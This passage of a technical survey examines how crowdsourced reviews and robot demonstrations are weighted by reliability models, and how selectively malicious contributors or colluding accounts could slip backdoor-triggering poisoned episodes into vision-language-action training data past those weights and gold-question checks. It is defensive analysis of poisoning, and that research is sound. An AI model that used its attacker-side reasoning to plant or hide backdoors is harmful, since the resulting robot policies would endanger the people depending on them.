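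$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w_j,x_i\rangle-\tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. In the paper's example, some annotators can tell ducks from geese, while others can also tell them from grebes. The threshold is how readily an annotator says yes. GLAD has no such term, and in the paper's simulations it did worse than majority voting when annotators' thresholds varied widely. The paper's model beat majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD on photographs of two similar bird species. ILEED, a method for learning from people of mixed ability, adapts the model to demonstrations.

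A reviewer of robot episodes might likewise be good at spotting a bad grasp but poor at checking instructions, and a model of this type could learn that from many episodes. But it could hardly learn that a reviewer lies only when a particular sticker is visible, because too few episodes would show the pattern.

### Weighted averages of numbers

Robot actions are numbers rather than labels, so the closest methods are those that combine numerical answers. Welinder and Perona (2010), in *Online crowdsourcing*, extended annotator ratings to measurements such as the corners of a box drawn around an object. A widely used method called CRH, short for conflict resolution on heterogeneous data, alternates between two simple updates. As Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) set out in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, it first computes a weighted average of the answers $x_i^u$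 to each item:

$$x_i^*=\frac{\sum_u w_u x_i^u}{\sum_u w_u}$$

It then gives each annotator $u$ a new weight based on how far their answers lie from those averages:

$$w_u=\log\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i}(x_i^k-x_i^*)^2}{\sum_{i}(x_i^u-x_i^*)^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of all annotators' squared distances, and the denominator is the sum for annotator $u$ alone. Suppose three annotators mark the video frame in which a gripper closes, and their squared distances over many episodes add up to 1, 4 and 95. Their weights are 4.61, 3.22 and 0.05. If they choose frames 100, 102 and 130 for one episode, the weighted average is 101, while the ordinary average is almost 111.

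Because this version adds up the distances rather than averaging them, someone who answers only a few items can get a high weight simply by having had less opportunity to be wrong. The Gaussian truth model, or GTM, largely avoids this. It weights each person by the inverse of a variance,

$$\sigma_u^2=\frac{2b+\sum_i(x_i^u-x_i^*)^2}{2(a+1)+n_u}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of items they answered and the constants $a$ and $b$ keep the estimate moderate until there is enough evidence.

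Both methods assume that each item has one correct value. This is reasonable for the moment a gripper closes or the position of a cup, but often wrong for the actions themselves, since two different routes around an obstacle can both be correct.

### How a trusted annotator can outvote honest ones

Suppose an item has two equally likely labels, A and B. Two annotators whom the model rates as 80% accurate answer A, and one whom it rates as 99% accurate answers B. The odds in favour of B are

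$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}=\frac{0.2\times0.2\times0.99}{0.8\times0.8\times0.01}=\frac{99}{16}$$

so the model chooses B with 86% confidence. If the ratings are right for this item, it should. But perhaps the third annotator earned that 99% by answering honestly on 990 of 1,000 items and lying on the ten they cared about. The rating is then perfectly accurate as an average and useless for those ten items. Without the lie, the two honest answers would have made A 94% likely. It would take four honest annotators with 80% ratings to outvote the liar.

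Basic EM can give one annotator even more power because it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. If it estimates that an annotator never answers B when the truth is A, a single B from that annotator rules out A, however many others chose A. Pullin and colleagues' software instead starts from a weak assumption equivalent to about eight earlier answers, 60% of them correct. With two labels, an annotator who gives 20 correct answers out of 20 for a given true label then has an estimated accuracy of 89% rather than 100%. Reaching 99% takes 312 correct answers in a row. A patient attacker could still reach a high estimate, but would need more correct answers to do so.

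Even without an attacker, this kind of weighting depends on accurate ratings of reviewers. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (Tarable, Nordio and colleagues, 2016) found that choosing the most probable label became less accurate quickly as the ratings got worse. Rough ratings were still very useful for assigning tasks. However, giving more episodes to highly rated reviewers would also give more chances to lie to an attacker who had patiently earned a high rating.

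### What the calculation assumes

The models assume that annotators make independent errors, that most of them are honest, and that each behaves the same way on every item. Annotators can violate all of these assumptions by colluding and by deliberately mislabeling only selected items.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 in the example assumes that the annotators make **independent errors**. If the second annotator had copied the first, their two answers would deserve odds of 4 to 1 rather than 16 to 1. If one party secretly ran ten accounts, known as *Sybil accounts*, and submitted the same 80% answer from each, the calculation would give odds of about a million to one. Honest reviewers can share errors too, since those who watch the same video may all miss a fumble hidden behind the robot's hand. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues) models the dependence that arises when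 annotators can see earlier answers. That helps when the organiser knows who saw what, but colluders can share answers elsewhere.

**An honest majority** is necessary because agreement alone cannot show which side is right. With two labels, swapping every inferred label and reversing every error table explains the answers equally well. The models resolve this by favouring the version in which most annotators are usually right. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that if each item has three honest, perfectly accurate annotators and four colluders who always give the wrong answer, both majority voting and EM that starts from the majority get every item wrong. EM would also estimate the honest annotators' accuracy as zero.

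Attackers need a majority of reviewers only on the episodes they target. Suppose 10% of reviewers are malicious and the organiser randomly assigns three reviewers to each episode. Malicious reviewers would then be the majority on 2.8% of episodes. An attacker who submitted 100 poisoned episodes could expect about three to be accepted even if honest reviewers recognised every one, although the roughly 97 rejections should attract attention. If reviewers can choose their own episodes, an attacker with two accounts can decide the outcome for any episode.

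Selective malice breaks the assumption of **constant behaviour** most directly, because one person can do it without accomplices. Colluders can also be selective, coordinating on only a few chosen items. If two accounts coordinate on ten items in 1,000, their overall agreement rate changes by at most one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Honest annotators also change as they get tired or improve with practice. This gives an organiser reason to give recent answers more weight, but that does not help against someone who chooses when to lie.

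### An attack tuned to the weights

Fang and colleagues tested how far malicious accounts could shift the results of CRH and GTM by tailoring their answers to the formula. In the strongest attack, the attacker knows the formula and all the honest answers. A program repeatedly calculates the weights that the false answers would receive and changes those answers to move the targeted results further. Every false value stays within the range of the honest answers to the same item, so it does not stand out as an outlier.

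One of their datasets, Emotion, contains 700 short texts, each with ten ratings on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% of annotators malicious, the attack on CRH produced an average estimation error of 93.69 on 60 targeted texts. This error is the mean squared change in the ratings, so the typical change was about 9.7 points.

A 9.7-point change is still large for the number of accounts involved. Making 10% of the annotators malicious meant adding four accounts to the original 38, and each targeted text had one false rating and ten honest ones. With equal weights, the false rating would have had to be more than 100 points from the honest average to cause that change, so unequal weights probably caused much of it. The malicious accounts gained weight by mostly agreeing with the other annotators on targeted items they had little chance of changing. In a test with 20% malicious annotators, they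 ended up with higher weights than the honest ones under CRH and lower variances under GTM, so an organiser who removed the lowest-rated annotators would have removed mostly honest ones.

Random false answers, which are closer to noise, only slightly raised the error of the formulas that this attack exploited. The attack did less damage when attackers could see only some of the honest answers, but usually still more than simpler attacks did.

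Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the answers to an item by value, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. For the Emotion data they used four groups, so an extreme false rating would fall into an outer group and have little effect on the median. The second defence measures how much leaving out each annotator changes the results, and removes the most influential annotators before calculating the averages.

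Both defences substantially reduced the errors, and removing influential annotators worked better. But that method had an unfair advantage, because the organiser knew there was an attack and how many accounts were malicious. In practice, an organiser would have to guess how many people to remove and could lose honest experts whose answers are influential because they are good. The median defence does not need this information, but it weakens as the number of attackers grows. With 30% malicious accounts, its squared error on a set of temperature forecasts was still 14.57, which corresponds to a typical change of 3.8 degrees.

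### Methods designed for adversaries

Jagabathula and colleagues look for annotators involved in too many disagreements. Their simpler method divides one penalty point among everyone who gave the same answer to a disputed item. If nine annotators say "success" and one says "failure", the nine get a ninth of a point each and the dissenter gets a full point. Colluders can beat this method by outnumbering the honest annotators on an item, which shrinks each colluder's share of the penalty. The stricter method assigns each answer's whole point to one annotator who gave it, and spreads the points as evenly as possible across annotators. Annotators with many disputed answers then collect many points, even if their accomplices agree with them.

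For the stricter method, the team proved an upper limit on the number of items that a given number of adversaries can corrupt, whatever strategy they use. The limit requires at least one correct honest answer to every item and depends on who labelled what. They also proved that no method can prevent all the damage using the answers alone. If $k$ adversaries face $r$ perfectly accurate honest annotators on each item, they can corrupt at least

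$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lfloor\frac{k}{r}\right\rfloor$$

items in the worst case, provided that honest annotators outnumber them overall. Thirty accounts facing three honest reviewers per episode could therefore get at least five episodes wrongly approved or rejected. Five wrong labels hardly affect the accuracy of a large dataset. But the DropVLA attack needed even fewer poisoned episodes to plant a backdoor in a small one.

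The method also helped on five real labelling datasets, where removing up to ten annotators raised the accuracy of majority voting by between 0.5 and 6.2 percentage points. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the team reported the best result from removing between one and ten people, and an organiser without the true labels could not tell which number was best. The annotators the method removed included some who gave nearly every item the same label and others whose answers had no relation to the truth. These results are good evidence about careless and biased annotators, but the evidence about sophisticated attackers is mathematical.

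*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) presents a method that works even when most raters are dishonest. People rate items that other people produced, much as reviewers might rate robot episodes. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, and the rest can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. After everyone else has finished, the organiser rates a few randomly chosen items. Reliable raters should roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large cluster. There can be at most $1/\alpha$ disjoint clusters of that size, and the organiser uses the extra ratings to choose which one to trust. Without those ratings, the problem would be unsolvable when most raters are dishonest, because the attackers could copy the reliable group's pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle which items receive which ratings.

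The guarantee is that the organiser can select a share $\beta$ of the items whose average quality is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best possible selection, with 99% probability. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of ratings required is

$$\text{per rater: }\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\qquad\text{by the organiser: }\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

The numbers of ratings needed from the organiser and from each rater do not grow with the size of the dataset if raters and items grow together, but both grow quickly as the organiser tolerates fewer bad items. To keep the better half of a pool with at most 10% bad episodes, the organiser must provide about 200 ratings. Reducing that limit to 0.31%, the lowest poisoning rate in the DropVLA experiment, raises the number to about 200,000. If half of the raters are reliable, each rater must already provide about 160,000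 ratings at the 10% level, although Steinhardt and colleagues say that this requirement is probably not optimal. These figures show how the work grows rather than how many ratings would be needed in practice. Still, a method that efficiently keeps the average quality high can need a very large number of ratings to exclude a few poisoned episodes.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) relaxes other assumptions. Its algorithm correctly estimates annotators' error rates even when almost half of them collude perfectly and make different errors on different tasks. However, knowing that an annotator is wrong 1% of the time does not identify which of their labels are wrong.

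*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) divides annotators into two groups based on how often each pair agrees, using a mathematical pattern that honest annotators' agreement rates follow. To tell which group is honest, the organiser needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority. The method then combines the suspects' answers into a single vote, so if it identifies a hundred colluding accounts, together they have no more say than one person. It requires more than $K^2$ honest annotators for $K$ possible labels, so at least five for a yes-or-no question. It also assumes that attackers cannot see the honest answers, which an organiser could enforce by keeping reviews private until everyone has finished.

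### Reviewing robot episodes

For ordinary noise, there is a good case for using these models to judge whether episodes succeeded and whether their instructions match what the robot did. Reviewers probably make enough mistakes on these questions for a model to estimate who makes them. Having three people watch every successful DROID episode at normal speed would take just over 1,000 person-hours but no robot time. None of these experiments used robot demonstrations, so the benefit is inferred from image and text labelling.

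For poisoned episodes, much depends on whether reviewers can see anything wrong. If careful reviewers notice that the instruction in a GoBA episode doesn't fit the movement, a reliability model could help their answers prevail over those of careless ones. But honest reviewers who watch only the video might approve a DropVLA or State Backdoor episode just as readily as a clean one, in which case their answers would not change the odds at all:

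$$\frac{P(\text{all approve}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{all approve}\mid\text{clean})}\approx1$$

Adding more reviewers would not help, and because they all agreed, the model would rate them as highly reliable.

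## Estimating the skill of people who demonstrate tasks

Contributors seldom record the same scene, so an organiser can't compare their demonstrations like answers to the same question. But if several people act in similar situations, software can learn what they usually do and estimate how closely each person keeps to it. This handles random errors well in simulation, but errors that follow a pattern cause more trouble. A contributor who plants a trigger in a few episodes would probably keep a good rating, although this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

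### Labels that several people can give

Agreement models such as Dawid–Skene need no adaptation for labels that people add after the recording, such as whether the attempt succeeded, what the instruction was, or when the robot moved from one subtask to the next. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing robot data, adds labels for the phase in which an attempt failed and the uses the recording is suitable for. It scored automated suitability labels against a consensus of experts.

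For *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to watch videos of 3,000 robot episodes and write commands that matched what the robot did, collecting two descriptions per episode. A robot arm had produced the episodes while learning by trial and error, so many showed nothing useful. The team dropped episodes if workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600. The robot succeeded in an average of 66% of trials across five tasks with this filter, and 26% without it. The gap is large, although each task had only ten trials.

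This is good evidence that cheap human labels can remove useless recordings, but it doesn't support reliability models, because Nair and colleagues did not estimate how far to trust each worker. Two answers per episode would provide little data for such estimates. Free text also makes agreement hard to count, a problem that multiple-choice questions would avoid. Two of the most common descriptions were "open the left drawer" (140 times) and "open left drawer" (101 times), which a simple comparison would treat as a disagreement.

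The workers wrote the instructions from the video alone. If an organiser replaced contributors' instructions in the same way, any planted trigger word would disappear, but a trigger object or an altered action would remain. SmolVLA's automatic rewriting could not guarantee removal of the trigger word.

### How ILEED works

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted Welinder's annotator model to actions. Their method, ILEED, describes each situation $s$ by a list of numbers $f_\phi(s)$, which stand for the skills it calls for, and each demonstrator $i$ by a list $\omega_i$, which stands for how good they are at each skill. The demonstrator's expertise in that situation is

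$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(\langle f_\phi(s),\omega_i\rangle\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first number stands for grasping and the second for steering, and a demonstrator has the list (3, −1). In a situation that calls only for grasping, (1, 0), their expertise is 0.95. In one that calls only for steering, (0, 1), it is 0.27.

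The next step links expertise to actions. Where the robot chooses among $K$ separate actions, the model assumes that a demonstrator acts like an expert with probability $\rho$ and otherwise picks at random:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{K}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert policy. With four actions and an expertise of 0.6, a demonstrator chooses the expert's action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time.

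Robot arms need continuous actions, so there the expert policy is a mixture of bell curves, and low expertise widens each of them:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(a;\ \mu_j(s),\ \frac{\sigma_j^2(s)}{\rho_i(s)}\right)$$

The several curves leave room for more than one correct route.

Nobody tells ILEED who is skilled. It fits the policy, the situation lists and the demonstrator lists together, choosing the values that make all the recorded actions most probable. The effect is easiest to see with one bell curve and one expertise score per person. Apart from constants, each recorded step then adds

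$$\frac{\rho_i}{2\sigma^2}\,(a-\mu)^2-\frac{1}{2}\log\rho_i$$

to the loss. The first term is the squared error of ordinary behavioural cloning, multiplied by the person's score. The second stops the model from reducing the loss by simply giving everyone a score near zero. The best score for each person is the expert's variance divided by that person's average squared distance from the policy, up to a maximum of 1. Someone whose actions scatter twice as widely as an expert's has four times the squared distance, so their steps get a quarter of the weight.

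If every score is 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the expert policy minimises the loss, but other policies may do so too. Their conditions for a unique answer include knowing the right situation lists in advance. They also assume that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every situation. This assumption fails in a pooled dataset, where most contributors never enter each other's rooms.

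### Tests with random and human errors

ILEED did best in simulated grid games. In the hardest test, one demonstrator out of ten acted almost perfectly and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. In a game with moving obstacles, where the maximum score is about 1, ILEED's policy scored 0.91 and ordinary cloning scored 0.18. Finding the good demonstrator explains only part of that gap, because ILEED also scored higher when all ten were competent, with 0.94 against 0.63 for cloning. Going from ten competent demonstrators to one lowered ILEED's score by 0.03 and cloning's by 0.45, which is a fairer comparison of the two methods.

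The reliability models for labels usually need an honest majority, but here a single competent person was enough because random errors are spread across different actions. With five possible actions, nine people acting at random choose each one 1.8 times on average, so adding one expert raises the right action's average to 2.8, the highest of the five. Nine people who all made the same mistake would outvote the expert.

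The human test used data from Robomimic, a benchmark for which six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of a simulated task called Square. In this task, a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. Robomimic labels two operators "Better", two "Okay" and two "Worse". The baseline was behavioural cloning with a network that remembers earlier steps.

| Operators in the training data | Cloning succeeded | ILEED succeeded | Difference |
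|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | +7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | +8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | +6.7 |
| Worse and Okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | +4.0 |
| Worse and Better | 73.3% | 77.3% | +4.0 |
| Okay and Better | 74.0% | 77.3% | +3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |
| Average | 61.6% | 66.4% | +4.8 |

ILEED helped on average, but its largest gains came on pairs of operators with the same label, and it gave no gain on the full mixture, which most resembles a pooled dataset. This is odd because a method that separates good operators from bad ones should help most when the data contains both. Part of the benefit may come from allowing for noise in everyone's actions rather than from telling people apart. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

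The table also shows that discarding weak operators' demonstrations can hurt performance. Ordinary cloning scored 78% with all 300 demonstrations and 66% with only the 100 from the two best operators.

Beliaev and colleagues found that letting expertise vary with the situation didn't improve results in three of their four experiments, including Square, so they used one score per person there. Varying expertise helped only in a test designed for it, in which three demonstrators were each expert in one of three consecutive games and acted almost at random in the others. The full method scored 0.70, compared with 0.19 for a version with one score per person and 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Real contributors' strengths are unlikely to differ so clearly from one situation to another.

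### What a skill score leaves out

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in skill between the operators Robomimic labels "Better" and "Worse" depends on how it is measured. They trained policies on various numbers of demonstrations and calculated how many from the "Worse" operators were needed to match one from the "Better" operators. On Square, the figure was 1.55 with the benchmark's 25-second limit and 1.11 with 100 seconds. Most of the difference at 25 seconds came from policies finishing late, because the "Worse" operators worked slowly and policies trained on their data did too. On a second task, moving a can between bins, the figure fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so more of that gap was a real difference in success.

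A half-and-half mix of the two operator groups' data for Square needed 13% more demonstrations than the groups' separate values predicted, and more time did not close the gap. Even with the two "Better" operators, policies trained on one operator's data succeeded more often at 40 demonstrations than a policy trained on both. The value of a person's data therefore depends partly on whose data it is combined with, and a score assigned to the person cannot capture that.

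Using a large VLA does not necessarily solve the problem of low-quality demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that selecting better demonstrations still improved π0 after its extensive pretraining.

### Errors that follow a pattern

ILEED treats unskilled people as noisy versions of experts, but many make consistent mistakes, such as always grasping a cup too near the rim. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) therefore gives each demonstrator separate parameters for how erratic they are and how their apparent goal differs from the right one. Its method, IRLEED, infers the goal behind the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that achieves it.

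In a game about landing a spacecraft, ILEED's policy scored 106% of the best demonstrator's result and IRLEED's scored 118% when the demonstrators were erratic but had the right goal. When the demonstrators were steady but had a distorted goal, ILEED's score fell to 85%, while IRLEED's was 114%.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, reports weaker results for ILEED. It used four simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. Six demonstrators each supplied a mixture of steps from a well-trained policy and a half-trained one, with the well-trained share ranging from 10 to 90%. ILEED did slightly better than ordinary cloning on two bodies and worse on the other two, so its skill estimates gave no consistent benefit.

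The team's own method, LEOS-IL, first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each step. A step that looks typical of skilled people is probably good, and a person who supplies many good steps is probably skilled, so the method alternates between estimating step quality and demonstrator skill, much as Dawid–Skene does. It has the same ambiguity about which side is right, so an expert checks five steps to resolve it, although one was usually enough.

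LEOS-IL estimated the good shares to within 0.004 on average. When the true shares were between 5 and 15%, it overestimated every demonstrator's share but still ranked them correctly. Its policies scored far higher than ILEED's, but they were also trained by interacting with the simulator, while ILEED learned only from recordings. The experiments used simulated bodies with numerical states and did not test a VLA trained on camera images from many institutions.

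Adapting ILEED to a VLA would take some work because its formula widens an explicit probability distribution over actions, which flow-matching policies do not provide in a convenient form. The nearest equivalent would be to multiply each contributor's share of the loss by a score.

### Skill, equipment and laboratory

All six Robomimic operators performed the same tasks in the same simulator. In a pooled dataset, each contributor usually brings their own robot, cameras, room and choice of task, so a poor score may be mostly due to those differences rather than the contributor's skill.

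Skilled players can produce recordings that are poor training data, as Beliaev and Pedarsani found in tests on two Atari games. They combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of human players. The human recordings came from screenshots in web browsers, and their colours and timing didn't match the environment in which the policy had to play. Policies trained on the human data alone performed very poorly. In the game Q*bert, ILEED scored 0 when trained on the human data and 5,926 when trained on the program's data.

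Robot equipment can have similar effects. The Maniformer team timed people using a robot to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind it for *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. The median time was 35.7 seconds with hand controllers for every part of the body, and 16.7 seconds when software coordinated the waist and a headset steered the base and head. If two laboratories had equally skilled operators, those using the first setup would seem much slower.

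In a simplified form, the quality that an organiser observes is

$$q = \text{skill of the person}+\text{effect of the laboratory}+\text{effect of the task}+\text{noise}$$

If each person works in only one laboratory, the average skill of its operators cannot be separated from the laboratory's own effect. Adding 10 points to everyone's skill and subtracting 10 from the laboratory's effect leaves every prediction unchanged. More episodes will not fix this unless they link laboratories, for example through operators who record in two of them or a robot that travels between them. DROID, whose collectors all used the same equipment, at least permits comparisons between people at the same institution. Open community uploads usually permit less comparison, and *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) notes that pools of different robots have both poor samples and mismatched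 action formats.

ILEED can also give bad data a high score when one person supplies all the data for a room. It can then compare that person only with a policy learned from their own actions, so it measures consistency. For example, an arm whose joint sensor has a fixed error would produce consistent recordings and could score well. Pan and colleagues warn that ILEED's estimates can become badly biased when demonstrators visit different situations.

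The LEOS-IL paper argues that its method does not need every demonstrator to cover the same ground, but the method assumes that demonstrators differ only in their share of good steps. Contributors to a pool may also differ in their surroundings, so a classifier could identify one from the wallpaper. If only one person supplies a certain kind of step, the formula favours rating that step good when the person's estimated share of good steps is above average, and bad when the share is below average. For example, suppose six contributors supply equal amounts of data, the average share is 50%, and one contributor's share is 90%. That person would then have supplied 30% of all the good steps and about 3% of the bad ones, so the formula favours rating a step that only they supply as good, whatever it contains.

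### Scoring the episode rather than the person

Some of these problems go away if people judge each episode directly. *π0.7* (2026), a successor to π0, used annotators to score episodes from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake. During training, the policy receives these labels and the episode's length as part of its instructions. In use, the instructions always specify quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the range in the data. The policy can then learn from clumsy and failed episodes without treating them as examples to follow.

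This doesn't require estimating anyone's skill, and a contributor's good episodes aren't penalised for their bad ones, but annotators must be able to see what is wrong. Organisers can also act earlier. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes giving operators written feedback straight after each episode, so they can correct a fault before repeating it.

### A contributor who is dishonest in 1% of episodes

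A selectively malicious contributor performs well in most episodes and plants a trigger in the rest. Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on random noise and uneven skill, and Pan and colleagues tested structured mistakes. Neither team included planted triggers, so the following argument is untested.

Suppose the attacker is as precise as an expert in 99% of steps, and in the other 1% the planted action is three standard deviations away from the right one. With the expert's variance set to 1, the attacker's average squared distance is

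$$1+0.01\times 3^2=1.09$$

which gives a score of 1/1.09, or 0.92. An honest novice whose actions scatter twice as widely as an expert's gets 0.25, so the attacker's data has nearly four times the novice's weight. More extreme actions would show up better. At ten standard deviations, the score falls to 0.5, which is still twice the novice's. An attacker could limit the damage by changing only a few steps in each bad episode.

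Even these figures apply only before the policy learns the trigger. ILEED trains the policy and the skill scores together, so once the policy predicts the planted actions, they no longer count as errors and the attacker's score recovers.

A low score would not necessarily help anyway. With the scores as weights, the average of $h$ honest steps and $m$ planted ones becomes

$$\mu=\frac{h\,\rho_{\text{honest}}\,a_{\text{honest}}+m\,\rho_{\text{attacker}}\,a_{\text{attacker}}}{h\,\rho_{\text{honest}}+m\,\rho_{\text{attacker}}}$$

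When the trigger is a common object that appears in ten honest steps for every planted one, cutting the attacker's score from 1 to 0.25 reduces their share of the prediction from 9% to about 2%. But when honest episodes never contain the trigger, $h$ is zero, the scores cancel out and the prediction is the attacker's action. A low weight would still slow down the learning of the trigger, which might matter in a short training run, but only a weight of zero is certain to remove it.

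Letting expertise vary with the situation doesn't solve this, because there are no honest actions to compare with the attacker's when the trigger is present. The attacker's consistent actions also raise the estimated expertise, because a narrow bell curve fits them best. Random planted actions would lower it, but they made the attack weaker in the State Backdoor experiments.

The newer methods have similar gaps. IRLEED could treat the planted behaviour as the attacker's personal goal, but it penalises large personal deviations to avoid overfitting, so attributing the behaviour to the shared goal may incur a smaller penalty. LEOS-IL would tend to classify as good any steps that only the attacker supplies, if the attacker had built up an above-average record.

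With π0.7's labels, the effect of a poisoned episode depends on how annotators label it. If they approve it, the policy learns the planted behaviour under the same label that the developers request in use. If they mark it as a mistake, the robot would later encounter the trigger together with a request for no mistakes, a combination it never saw in training, and might behave properly. But training omits all the quality labels 15% of the time, so the policy could also learn the trigger without them.

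## Testing contributors on tasks with known answers

Agreement models and skill scores rate contributors by comparing them with one another. An organiser who already knows the right answer to a task can instead test people directly. Crowdsourcing platforms call such a test item a *gold question*, and a *gold check* applies the same idea to people, episodes or trained policies. Gold checks are good at finding careless reviewers and failed recordings, but much weaker against backdoors, because a contributor who plants a trigger can pass every test that doesn't include it.

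### Gold questions in crowdsourcing

An organiser usually makes gold questions by having experts answer a small set of items, then mixes them, unmarked, into the ordinary work. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of CrowdFlower, a commercial crowdsourcing platform. Workers begin with a quiz of ten gold questions. Each later page holds nine ordinary questions and one gold question, and workers must get at least 70% of the gold questions right to count as trusted.

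A good gold question has one clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. The answers should also be evenly spread, or someone who always clicks "success" could pass. Ideally, no question appears often enough for workers to recognise it, but that requires a large set, which is expensive because experts have to answer every gold question and the organiser pays workers for answers that add nothing to the dataset.

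Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed a cheaper method called *programmatic gold*. Software takes an item with a known answer and introduces a specific error, so the correct response to the altered item is also known. The organiser can choose errors that workers often miss. For robot data, software could pair an episode of a robot putting a cup on a shelf with the instruction "put the plate in the sink", then flag reviewers who approve it as not paying attention.

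Gold questions work better for testing reviewers than demonstrators. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that researchers have studied them mainly for multiple-choice questions and that some of the methods don't carry over to other tasks. A reviewer's answer to "Did the robot complete the task?" is either right or wrong, but a demonstration is harder to check against a known answer because there is no single right way to move an arm around a bottle.

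### How many gold questions are enough

Suppose a careful reviewer judges episodes with 90% accuracy and a careless one with 60%. If a test has $n$ questions and a pass mark of $c$, a reviewer with accuracy $p$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=c}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

| Test | Careful reviewer fails | Careless reviewer passes | Someone guessing yes or no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
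| 4 questions, 3 to pass | 5.2% | 47.5% | 31.3% |
| 10 questions, 7 to pass | 1.3% | 38.2% | 17.2% |
| 10 questions, 8 to pass | 7.0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| 20 questions, 16 to pass | 4.3% | 5.1% | 0.6% |

A ten-question quiz with a 70% pass mark keeps almost every careful reviewer but admits more than a third of careless ones. A quiz needs about 20 questions to reject only around 5% of careful reviewers and admit only around 5% of careless ones.

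Testing more has a cost, because every gold question takes the place of an ordinary one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker guesses consistently too high or too low, and the organiser uses $k$ gold questions to measure and subtract that bias. If $r$ workers answer each ordinary question and the random error of one answer has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the combined answer is

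$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Adding a second gold question shrinks the bracket from 2 to 1.5, but adding a 21st barely changes it, and each added question lowers $r$. The best $k$ is roughly the square root of the number of questions each worker answers. For 100 questions, the exact formula gives 9, or 15 if workers also differ in how erratic they are.

An organiser who combines gold questions with agreement between workers needs even fewer gold questions. In the simplest model, one gold question per worker is enough for a job with 10,000 workers and 10,000 ordinary questions, where each worker answers 100. But Liu and colleagues warn that the combined method can do badly when the model is wrong about how workers make mistakes.

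These figures are about noise, not deliberate lies. A reviewer who wants to get their own poisoned episodes approved knows which ones those are, so they can answer everything else honestly and pass the gold questions without knowing which they were. Even if the gold questions were a random sample of everything the reviewer saw, and the reviewer lied about 1% of episodes, it would take 299 of them for a 95% chance of including a lie, and one wrong answer would look like an honest mistake.

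### When workers recognise the test

Workers who only want to save effort do benefit from knowing which questions are gold, even without knowing the answers, because they can be careful on those questions and rush the rest. Checco and colleagues showed that a group of workers can often identify these questions by pooling what its members have seen, because questions from a small gold set come up more often than ordinary ones.

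The team simulated this with the logs of two real labelling jobs. They assumed that all workers colluded, answered the suspected gold questions as they originally had, and skipped the work on the rest. In the larger job, with 230 workers and about 4% gold questions, workers could save around half their time and stay above the 70% pass mark. In some versions of the other job, they needed a fifth of the original time. If only 10% of workers colluded, the savings would be negligible, because the group would see too few repeats.

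People given this information did not behave as the simulation assumed. In a later version of the work, Checco and colleagues ran an experiment with 244 workers, some of whom saw a coloured box around every gold question. Those workers spent longer on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall, and average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The workers knew that the organiser had supplied the marking tool and had no reason to sabotage the job, so the result is reassuring only about ordinary workers.

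Several obvious countermeasures turned out to be expensive or ineffective:

- **Using more gold questions** makes recognition harder, but the team estimated that going from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job.
- **Showing the least-used gold questions first** made no significant difference in a simulation.
- **Timing the answers** could expose people who rush through ordinary questions, but it also penalises honest workers who are fast.
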